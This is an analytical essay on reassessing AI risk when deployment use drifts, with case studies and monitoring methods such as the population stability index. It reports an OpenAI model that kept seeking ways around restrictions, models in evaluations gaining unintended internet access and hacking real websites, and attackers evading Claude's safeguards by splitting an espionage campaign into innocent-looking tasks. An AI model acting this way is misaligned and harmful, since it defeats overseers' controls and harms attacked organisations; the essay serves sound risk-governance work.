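In 2026, OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model that could work on a task for hours or days without help. Some employees had been using the model under monitoring when it began to behave in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

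The failures arose because OpenAI had designed its tests for shorter tasks than the ones employees gave the model. This mismatch is similar to context drift, but not an example of it, because the model was new. A model that works for days has more opportunities to take an unwanted action, and each step may look acceptable even if the whole sequence does not.

OpenAI used the failures to write new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that examines the whole task and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that all those they missed were low in severity. Some employees had been using the model again for several weeks by 20 July, when OpenAI published its account. OpenAI did not say when it had paused use of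 the model, so outsiders can't tell how long the problems took to find.

Close monitoring of a small group of users allowed a quick response, but at least one unwanted action had already affected people outside the company. The second assessment was also limited, because tests based on known failures provide little evidence about unseen ones, and a replayed task may go differently the next time.

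OpenAI concluded that tests should reflect the mix and length of tasks in real use. The same reasoning supports reassessing after context drift, but OpenAI did not promise to update the tests whenever the mix of tasks changes.

OpenAI also did not cite a clause of its frameworks as the reason for the pause. The written threshold it cited in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was for Astra's cybersecurity capability.

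Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the model's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), describes a 24-hour round of alignment tests before employees could use the model as an agent. The tests missed the model's most concerning behaviour, which appeared only after employees began using it under monitoring.

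### Claude and the espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into the networks of companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days, it investigated the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

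According to Anthropic, the attack depended on more capable models, agents that needed little human input, and access to many software tools, all of which had been missing or much less developed a year earlier. Attackers' use of the product had also changed. In intrusions that Anthropic identified in June, people still directed the work closely, while in September they left most of it to Claude. This resembles the move from supervised to unattended work among ordinary customers, though two operations are too few to establish a trend.

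Anthropic detected the campaign itself, but only after the hackers had broken into a handful of their targets. Anthropic did not report when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the hackers went unnoticed.

Besides the bans, Anthropic improved the classifiers that flag malicious cyber activity and began work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks. In its report, Anthropic does not mention a new risk assessment. It says the attack informed its "cyber harm policy frameworks", which may have involved some reassessment, but gives no details.

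Better detection was a sensible response, because the hackers had evaded the safeguards by splitting the attack into tasks that each looked innocent. A new risk assessment, by contrast, would have addressed how many similar campaigns might go undetected and whether the remaining risk was acceptable for an agent sold to the public.

Anthropic's formal assessments of catastrophic risk have barely covered that issue. In October 2025, after the campaign was discovered but before it was made public, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from the models it had deployed as of that summer. They rated the risk as very low but not fully negligible. The report covered harm that models might cause on their own initiative, so hackers' misuse of Claude was not directly relevant to its conclusion.

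The later Risk Reports have the same gap. A security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that offensive cyber has no chapter, rating or threshold of its own, even though it was the main reason for the changes in that edition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

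### What Anthropic's Risk Reports assume about use

Anthropic's reports acknowledge that use affects the risks they cover. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company writes that the likelihood of serious sabotage by a model is "sensitive to model capabilities and usage patterns". It considers such sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people are heavily involved in reviewing their work, but highly plausible if models routinely do major technical work with very little oversight. Because both capability and oversight differ between these examples, they don't show how much a change in oversight alone would matter.

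In the same report, Anthropic says it used Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, for research, training, security and safeguards, both with and without human operators. Anthropic knew less about use outside the company, but expected it to be substantial among the public, major governments and large technology companies. The description contains no figures, so it would not help anyone tell six months later whether governments had doubled their use or staff had stopped checking half of the model's work.

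Anthropic's reasoning also depends on use in less obvious ways. It argues that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have dangerous hidden goals partly because people had used earlier models widely, sometimes in fairly high-stakes work, and had seen no warning signs. That record would be much less informative if new uses differed greatly from old ones, for example if a government gave the model powers that nobody had given its predecessors.

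Anthropic is less confident that it can rule out harmful goals that appear only in particular situations. It accepts that this part of its argument depends on which scenarios it tests, and assumes that rare problems may exist in "novel domains" it has not discovered. Context drift can bring a model into such domains. Anthropic relied partly on its safeguards to manage this risk, and rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible.

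### Has Anthropic changed a rating because use had changed?

The published ratings contain no clear example. The closest is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview was both more capable than any earlier model and used more autonomously. But the model was new, and the report does not estimate how much of the added risk came from the way people used it.

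An assessment can also depend on who has access to the model. Because only a small group of customers could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic left harms that could arise through use outside the company out of its April update. The February report had covered sabotage inside other AI developers and governments, but the April update did not.

In June, Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5, to the general public. Anthropic recognised in the system card that general availability had created "new pathways from which harm could arise", but it did not raise its risk rating. The summary first gave the rating as "low", which Anthropic (2026) later corrected to "very low". However, Anthropic considered this wider access as part of its assessment of a new model.

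Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report. In the system card for a later model, Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives the same explanation. According to thezvi, models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old evaluations after the events at OpenAI.

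The rating therefore changed because Anthropic had learned more about its models' behaviour and its own monitoring, not because customers had begun to use the models differently. Still, Anthropic did revise its conclusion about models already in use, in a report that its policy required it to publish regularly.

The August report also disclosed that an assumption about safeguards had been wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its replies. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026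 Risk Report*.

The filters had never covered those platforms, so the gap did not come from a change in use. The error lasted through the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic listed the filters among its protections about nine months into the gap. A regular report can miss a whole deployment context if nobody checks that the safeguards run there.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What had changed | What revealed it | How long it took | What the company assessed again |
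|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and personal advice (2025) | Use, over about a year, and then the model | User feedback and a public backlash | Days to withdraw the update, and about five more months to add the distress tests | The August version of GPT-5, on two new tests |
| OpenAI's long-running model (2026) | A new model doing longer tasks | Monitoring of limited internal use | Not published | The model's behaviour and its safeguards |
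| Espionage with Claude Code (2025) | Models, tools and attackers' methods | Anthropic's detection, after some break-ins | Start date not published; ten days to investigate | No published risk assessment |
| Anthropic's misalignment rating (2026) | Anthropic's knowledge of incidents in its tests | A review of old evaluations after OpenAI's incident | Until the next regular Risk Report | The risk from its current models |

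Monitoring worked best for OpenAI's long-running model, which had few users and was closely watched by the company. With ChatGPT and Claude Code, the companies responded after a public backlash or successful break-ins. These cases are too few to estimate how often monitoring detects a problem before it causes harm, especially since companies may have little reason to publicise problems they catch early.

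The cases all involve weaknesses in handling extended use. ChatGPT's safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations, OpenAI's tests were not designed for a model that worked for days, and Claude's safeguards failed to detect an attack spread over many small tasks. An assessment based on single requests or short exchanges may therefore become outdated when people start using a model for longer work.

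Neither company cited a written trigger as its reason for acting in the ChatGPT, long-running model or espionage cases. Only Anthropic's new misalignment rating came out of a formal process, and that process started because of the date. A written trigger may still have applied in the other cases, since a company can follow its policy without quoting it in a blog post.

Companies may also have done reassessments that they never published. A review that finds the risk still acceptable rarely makes news, and announcing it would draw attention to the possibility that the original assessment was out of date. For example, OpenAI may already have sent the AI Office an updated Model Report because customers' use had changed.

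## How could a trigger detect a change in use?

A developer could detect a change in use by recording the mix of deployment contexts that its assessment assumed and comparing it with the actual mix at regular intervals. The comparison should give more weight to dangerous contexts, because a small shift to unattended agents can more than double the expected harm while hardly changing the overall mix. This is difficult mainly because developers may not know how often a model causes harm in each context and can't see much of what people do with it outside their own products.

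### Tying a safety argument to live data

Companies in fields such as aviation and self-driving cars write safety cases, which divide the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and support each with evidence. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed updating the safety case throughout a system's life. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues applied this idea to the most advanced AI models.

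UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to link claims in the safety case to indicators that each compare a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the linked claim no longer holds, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). The company must then look for the cause and respond, for example by updating the safety case, changing the software, making its cars drive more slowly or taking the whole fleet off the road.

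An AI developer could do the same with claims about use. If its safety case claimed that people review most of what agents do, the indicator could be the share of actions that run without approval, with a threshold of 30%. Once the share passed 30%, the developer would have to reopen every part of the argument that relied on human review.

The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading indicators, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly often. It does not allow companies to rely on lagging indicators alone. Usage data are mostly leading indicators, because people usually stop checking an agent some time before it does serious damage.

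A claim can also fail without its indicator moving, for instance if users keep approving every action but stop reading what they approve. Ratiu and colleagues suggest watching for losses that no indicator predicted. Such losses would show that the set of indicators is incomplete, but only after the harm has happened. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the method to robots that work alongside people, notes that real applications of it are still scarce.

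An indicator also needs a clear description of the original use to compare against. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight, or whether the term included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without such details, nobody could later show that use had gone beyond what the safety case covered. The reviewers recommend that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

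### Recording the mix

To build a trigger, a developer first has to sort interactions into contexts with different risks. Sorting by topic alone would group a chatbot that answers a tax question with an agent that files the tax return. The developer would also need to record which tools the model has, how long it works and whether anyone approves its actions.

The type of user can matter too. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers test their systems for an imagined typical adult, although the same reply may do more harm to a child or an isolated older person. If many teenagers started using a companion chatbot, a record that didn't include age would not show the change.

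Microsoft already runs a system that does much of the sorting a trigger would need. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model labels each session on up to 21 dimensions, including the user's intent, the subject and the expected output. Only the labels leave the protected environment, so staff do not read the conversations. Microsoft compares the labels with those of its test prompts and generates new test prompts every week to match current use.

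The system is meant to keep tests of product quality representative, and the dimensions that Levit and colleagues describe mostly concern the request. A trigger for reassessing risk would also need labels for permissions and supervision. But the system shows that a company with hundreds of millions of users can keep comparing its tests with actual use.

The developer then has to save the mix that its assessment assumed and the exact definition of each context. For a new model, it could start from the previous model's mix and adjust for expected changes. It should measure use over whole weeks, because people use chatbots differently at weekends. If it later replaces the model that labels conversations, it should label some conversations with both the old and new models. Otherwise, a difference between the labelling models could look like a change in use, as may have happened with the fall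 in automation in Anthropic's API data.

### The population stability index

Banks often use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their current customers still resemble the people on whose data they built a model. Researchers have also applied it to groups of AI agents, for example in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026). For deployment contexts, the formula is:

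PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Both factors are positive when a context's share grows and negative when it shrinks, so their product is positive either way. Every change therefore adds to the index, which is zero only when the mix is the same.

The usual rule of thumb is to raise an alarm at values above 0.25, but *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality in medical AI, uses 0.2. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, note that such rules are hard to justify statistically. Ordinary significance tests have a statistical basis, but with millions of conversations they would detect shifts too small to matter.

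In the invented example, use moved from 95% chat, 4.5% supervised coding and 0.5% unattended agents to 80%, 15% and 5%. The index is the sum of three terms:

- Chat: (0.80 − 0.95) × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.95) = 0.026
- Supervised coding: (0.15 − 0.045) × ln(0.15 ÷ 0.045) = 0.126
- Unattended agents: (0.05 − 0.005) × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.005) = 0.104

The total is about 0.26, just enough to raise an alarm. The table compares this shift with two others. The last column shows the new rate of harmful acts divided by the original rate.

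| Chat / supervised coding / unattended agents | PSI | Harmful acts per million interactions | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 4.5% / 0.5% (original mix) | 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 0.26 | 12.3 | 5.1 |
| 93% / 4.5% / 2.5% | 0.03 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 79% / 20.5% / 0.5% | 0.27 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

If unattended agents grow to 2.5% of use and chat falls to 93%, the index is only 0.03, which counts as stable, even though the rate of harmful acts has risen to 2.7 times the original. A move from chat to supervised coding produces the highest index in the table but raises that rate by only 60%.

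The index measures how much two mixes of use differ, without accounting for how dangerous each context is. If use shifted only from chat to unattended agents, the index would not reach 0.25 until those agents made up about 8.9% of use, when the rate of harmful acts would already be eight times the original. The index would also be 0.26 if use moved back from 80/15/5 to 95/4.5/0.5, although that shift would make use much safer.

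Other measures of the overall mix have similar weaknesses. Levit and colleagues convert the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1, into a score for how much better two mixes match than chance, and they call a score of at least two thirds "good". With these three contexts, the move to 93/4.5/2.5 scores about 0.88, and even the move to 80/15/5 scores about 0.67, on the border between "average" and "good". Their full system lets experts give some dimensions more weight, but a heavily weighted dimension can still hide growth in one small, dangerous category.

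The PSI also becomes infinite if a context had no share in the original mix, so a single conversation of a new kind would raise an alarm. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that small categories can cause false alarms and recommends calculating the index's margin of error. The Jensen–Shannon distance avoids infinite values but is less sensitive. A simple solution is to put rare contexts in an "other" category and have someone examine it whenever it grows.

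### Weighting the mix by risk

A better trigger would compare expected harm before and after the shift:

risk ratio = Σ (new share × harm rate × severity) ÷ Σ (old share × harm rate × severity)

With a limit of 2, this trigger would fire on both shifts towards unattended agents in the table, but not on the move to supervised coding. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) sets a similar goal for warnings in general, that they should detect harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. The developer could also cover total harm by multiplying the ratio by the growth in the number of interactions.

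This method is difficult to use because the developer needs a harm rate for every context. In the move to 93/4.5/2.5, the ratio is 2.7 if unattended agents commit 200 harmful acts per million interactions, but about 1.1 if they commit 10.

A rough estimate may be enough, though. In this example, the ratio passes 2 only if the rate for unattended agents is above about 95 per million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the developer would need about 32,000 test interactions with no harmful acts. That is a large test, but much easier than measuring the rate precisely.

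Harm rates can also become outdated. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies how real prompts change over time and differ between user groups and regions, and how this affects model performance. If unattended agents once sorted files and now manage payroll, their old harm rate may be wrong even if their share of use is the same.

If no credible rate exists, the developer can set a limit on the context's share, such as 3% for unattended agents. It could also rank contexts by how bad the consequences might be. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes monitoring each way a system could cause harm more or less closely depending on the severity of the possible harm, the number of people exposed, the strength of the safeguards, the quality of the evidence and the chance of noticing harm in time. Its rules use ordered categories, which require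 less data than numerical weights, but nobody has yet tested whether the rules prevent more harm than simpler methods.

### Measuring harm directly

A developer could also estimate harm in current use without relying on old rates for each context. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes having a model judge a large sample of outputs and people judge a much smaller one. The developer can then correct the estimate from the larger sample using the differences between the model's and people's judgments on the smaller one.

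The method raises an alarm when a cautiously low estimate of average risk since release exceeds a cautiously high estimate of the original risk by more than a set tolerance. As long as the true average stays within that tolerance of the original risk, the chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%, however long monitoring lasts.

The method averages risk since release, so it can react slowly to a recent change. If a model spent a year at 2.4 harmful acts per million interactions and then jumped to 12.3, the average would take almost four more months to double, even with perfect measurements. A developer could average over a shorter period, but would then have less evidence. Rare harms are also hard to measure directly, since even at the higher rate, a million randomly chosen interactions would contain only about 12 harmful acts. The method is better suited to more common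 problems, such as overconfident medical advice.

*CENTRY* (2026) points out that monitors like this detect that risk has passed a threshold but don't identify its source. A developer could measure harm directly to detect an increase and use the mix of contexts to help explain it.

### How accurately can a developer measure use?

Anthropic's Clio system shows how a developer can study use without staff reading conversations. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations, deletes groups with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model check the descriptions of the remaining groups for private information.

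Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations, and it assigned 94% of them to the right general category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, so a weekly run would cost about $2,500 a year. If a use made up 0.5% of conversations, a random sample of 100,000 would measure that share to within about 0.04 percentage points, provided the labels were correct.

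Errors in the labels are a bigger problem than sample size. If a classifier recognised 94% of unattended sessions but also labelled 1% of all other sessions as unattended, the measured share would be about 1.5% when the true share was 0.5%, and about 3.3% when it was 2.5%. A fivefold increase would then look like little more than a doubling. Clio's 94% figure is for topics, and supervision is harder to judge from logs. The developer would have to check some labels by hand and correct its estimates.

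Clio's privacy protections also remove some of the data a trigger needs, because Clio deletes groups of conversations below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study that challenges those protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. A use that made up 0.5% of a sample of 100,000 would account for 500 conversations, but Clio would delete them all if it divided them into 20 groups of 25. Counting a fixed category such as "unattended agent" across the whole sample would avoid this loss and reveal less about individual users.

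### Use the developer cannot see

The Clio study left out business customers, including those who used the API. Anthropic has since analysed API traffic, but a developer still sees less of how its API is used than of how its own products are used. The table shows what a developer can typically see, though this varies by contract.

| How people reach the model | What the developer can typically see | How it could learn more |
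|---|---|---|
| The developer's own product | Conversations, tools and approval settings | Check its labels by hand |
| API with stored data | Requests and tool calls, but often not human review | Ask customers how they supervise the model |
| API with no data retention | Mainly the amount of use | Label requests as they arrive and keep only totals |
| Another company's cloud service | Possibly only total use | Have the cloud company label requests and share totals |
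| Downloaded weights | Almost nothing | Surveys, incident reports and public data on tools |

These gaps can hide a dangerous shift. If a developer sees 60% of use and nothing changes there, its trigger will calculate a risk ratio of 1. But if unattended agents replace some chat in the other 40%, growing from 0.5% to 5% of that use, the true ratio is about 2.5.

Customers often opt out of data storage because they handle medical records, legal files or trade secrets, so their use may be riskier than average. A developer could apply Microsoft's approach and keep only the labels, but some contracts may rule out even that. When a cloud company resells a model, the cloud company's systems typically process the requests, so it may be the only company able to label them. As a condition of the sale, the developer could require the cloud company to report regular totals, which would have to use the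 same contexts as the developer's own figures so that the two could be combined.

Public data can reveal some of what developers miss. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied 177,436 tools published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Based on downloads, it estimated that tools that edit files, send money or otherwise change something rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period. Agents built on downloaded models can use the same public tools, so this method also covers some use that no developer can log.

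Such data can also give early warning. An unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added the feature to their chat products. Stein's method was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, who could use it to track agents that make payments. But a download doesn't show whether anyone used the tool, with which model or under what supervision. A sudden rise in payment tools would give several developers good reason to check their own data, but it would be poor evidence that a particular model had become riskier.

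*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* recommends combining data on how companies integrate a model, how people use the resulting applications and what harm follows. It also discusses placing traceable patterns in a model's outputs, which could help link harm to a particular model. A developer with no data should record the risk as unresolved, as Srivastava's framework requires.

### False alarms and manipulation

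A developer that monitors many contexts will get some false alarms by chance. If 20 independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one is 64%. The developer could wait until a shift has lasted two measurement periods before starting a full reassessment, but should respond sooner if the context is very dangerous. It could also compare each period with the same period in previous years, so that a rise in tax questions every April does not set off the trigger.

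The choice of contexts also affects whether an alarm sounds. If the developer in the example combined supervised coding and unattended agents into one category, the move to 80/15/5 would be recorded as a move from 95/5 to 80/20. The PSI would be about 0.23 instead of 0.26, too low to set off the alarm.

A developer could manipulate the risk ratio in the same way. In the original mix, the combined category would average 29 harmful acts per million. If the developer kept using that average after the move to 93/4.5/2.5, it would calculate a risk ratio of about 1.2 instead of 2.7. A developer might also combine the categories in good faith, because both involve coding tools, and not notice that doing so hid the shift.

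Definitions cause similar problems. One click that approves 100 actions could count as human supervision of all 100. The developer should therefore set its definitions before it sees the new data, and recalculate old figures whenever it changes a definition.

Updating the comparison point can also hide steady growth. If risk rose by 40% between six-monthly reports, and each report compared it only with the previous one, the ratio would never reach 2, even though risk would have almost quadrupled after two years. Also comparing each report with the last full assessment would reveal this growth.

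### Who should set the limit?

The developer knows the most about the model, but it also has a commercial reason to set a high threshold or none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that one company listed "unexpected post-deployment usage patterns" as a key risk to track but had not defined a threshold for action.

Williams and Scurrell argue that evaluation inside companies can't solve this problem, because companies want to release products and tend to test for failures their staff can imagine. They propose independent evaluation that continues after release. Outside evaluators would be less likely to excuse a dangerous trend in a profitable product. But they would depend on the developer's data, and might set limits that are easy to measure but have little to do with harm. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to propose the contexts and limits, and for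 a regulator or independent reviewer to approve them before release and receive the results.

The alarm limit should also leave time to respond. If the highest acceptable rate is 10 harmful acts per million, the rate is growing by 20% a month and a reassessment takes three months, the alarm should sound at about 5.8 per million, or 2.4 times the original rate. If it sounded only at 10, the rate would reach about 17 before the reassessment was finished.

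### What should follow an alarm?

The developer should first check that the data are correct and find out which context has grown. It can then test the model in that context, with the tools and permissions that customers now give it. If unattended agents had grown to 2.5% of use, for instance, the developer might test whether they make unauthorised payments, but it would not have to repeat its tests of chat.

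Srivastava proposes default rules for deciding how much of the old evidence still applies after a change. The rules depend on the size of the change and on how much each piece of evidence relies on what changed.

| How much the evidence relies on what changed | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | No longer valid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
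| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

A major shift to unattended work would invalidate evidence that people catch most mistakes, because that evidence relies on supervision. Tests of whether the model can help design a biological weapon would need only a review. A full reassessment makes sense when the shift affects several parts of the safety argument, or when targeted tests reveal unexpected harm.

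Srivastava's framework would need some adjustment to cover context drift. His examples of changes include new models, tools and permissions but not a new mix of uses, so the developer would have to add that. His rules also don't cover very small changes that add up, which is how most drift occurs, and he leaves each organisation to set a limit on the total. The framework is an untested proposal, which he illustrates with an invented customer-service agent.

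While tests are under way, the developer must decide whether to restrict access. An automatic restriction acts fastest, but a false alarm could interrupt a hospital's work. The developer could instead apply a narrow restriction, such as requiring human approval for payments and deletions, and leave other uses alone. Under Srivastava's rules, evidence that needs retesting can support existing use until a set deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more authority. The developer could therefore let current customers continue and postpone new permissions until the tests finish.

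Capping the number of unattended agents would limit the total damage, but each remaining agent would be as dangerous as before. Srivastava therefore requires any restriction linked to serious harm to include a safeguard that works outside the model and that tests have shown to be effective. For example, a payment system could reject any large transfer that a person had not approved.

These options are available only while the developer or a partner controls access. If people run downloaded weights on their own computers, the developer can warn them and offer a safer version, but it can't make them switch.
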